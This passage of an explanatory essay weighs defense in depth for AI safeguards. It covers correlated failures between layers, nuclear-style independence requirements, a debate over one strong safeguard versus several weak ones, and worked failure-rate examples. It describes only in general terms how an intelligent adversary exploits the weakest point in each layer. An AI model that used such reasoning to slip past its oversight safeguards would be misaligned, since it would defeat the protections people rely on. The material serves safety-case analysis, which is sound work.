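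Developers' own documents don't give a number either. OpenAI tries to make its safeguards fail in less similar ways, but it has not said how much their gaps overlap. The outside reviews in Anthropic's policy add independent readers rather than independent safeguards, though a reviewer could ask for the joint miss rate.

US nuclear rules are more demanding, since they call for independent layers and make applicants plan for protection software that fails in every channel. AI developers could do a similar exercise without waiting for better statistics, by assuming that every safeguard built on one model had failed and listing the protections that remained.

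### One strong safeguard or several weak ones

If so little can be claimed for a second layer, a developer might do better to put all its effort into the first. OscarD (2025) argues this in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* for cases where the adversary is intelligent. Such an adversary can look for the weakest point in each layer and, if skilled enough, may get through any number of weak layers with little extra effort. Chris Leong, a commenter, compares weak layers to a line of six children in front of a tank. More layers also make a system harder to think about, which raises the chance of a mistake in the safety case. For a superhuman AI, OscarD would much rather have one strong argument with easily checked steps than many vaguer ones.

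If each of a developer's safeguards misses 1 in 10 attacks and there is no evidence about how their failures depend on each other, the developer can claim only that at most 1 in 10 attacks will get past all of them. Adding more such safeguards does not lower that bound. A single safeguard that misses 1 in 10,000 attacks supports a bound a thousand times lower.

Zeshen, another commenter, replies that safety engineering doesn't treat this as a choice. Engineers add a second barrier because a barrier they think is excellent may not be, and having two doesn't justify making either one weaker. OscarD accepts that strong arguments are hard to find and may contain a flaw nobody has noticed, but points out that when budgets are limited, money spent on one layer can't go to another.

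Suppose the strong safeguard has a calculated failure rate of 1 in 10,000, but there is a 1% chance that the argument for it is wrong and the safeguard is useless. Its real failure rate is then about 1 in 100. Improving the calculated rate to 1 in 100,000 would hardly change that. Adding a weaker second safeguard that misses 10% of attacks would cut the real rate to about 1 in 1,000, as long as it doesn't depend on the same argument and the attacker can't get past it by trying repeatedly.
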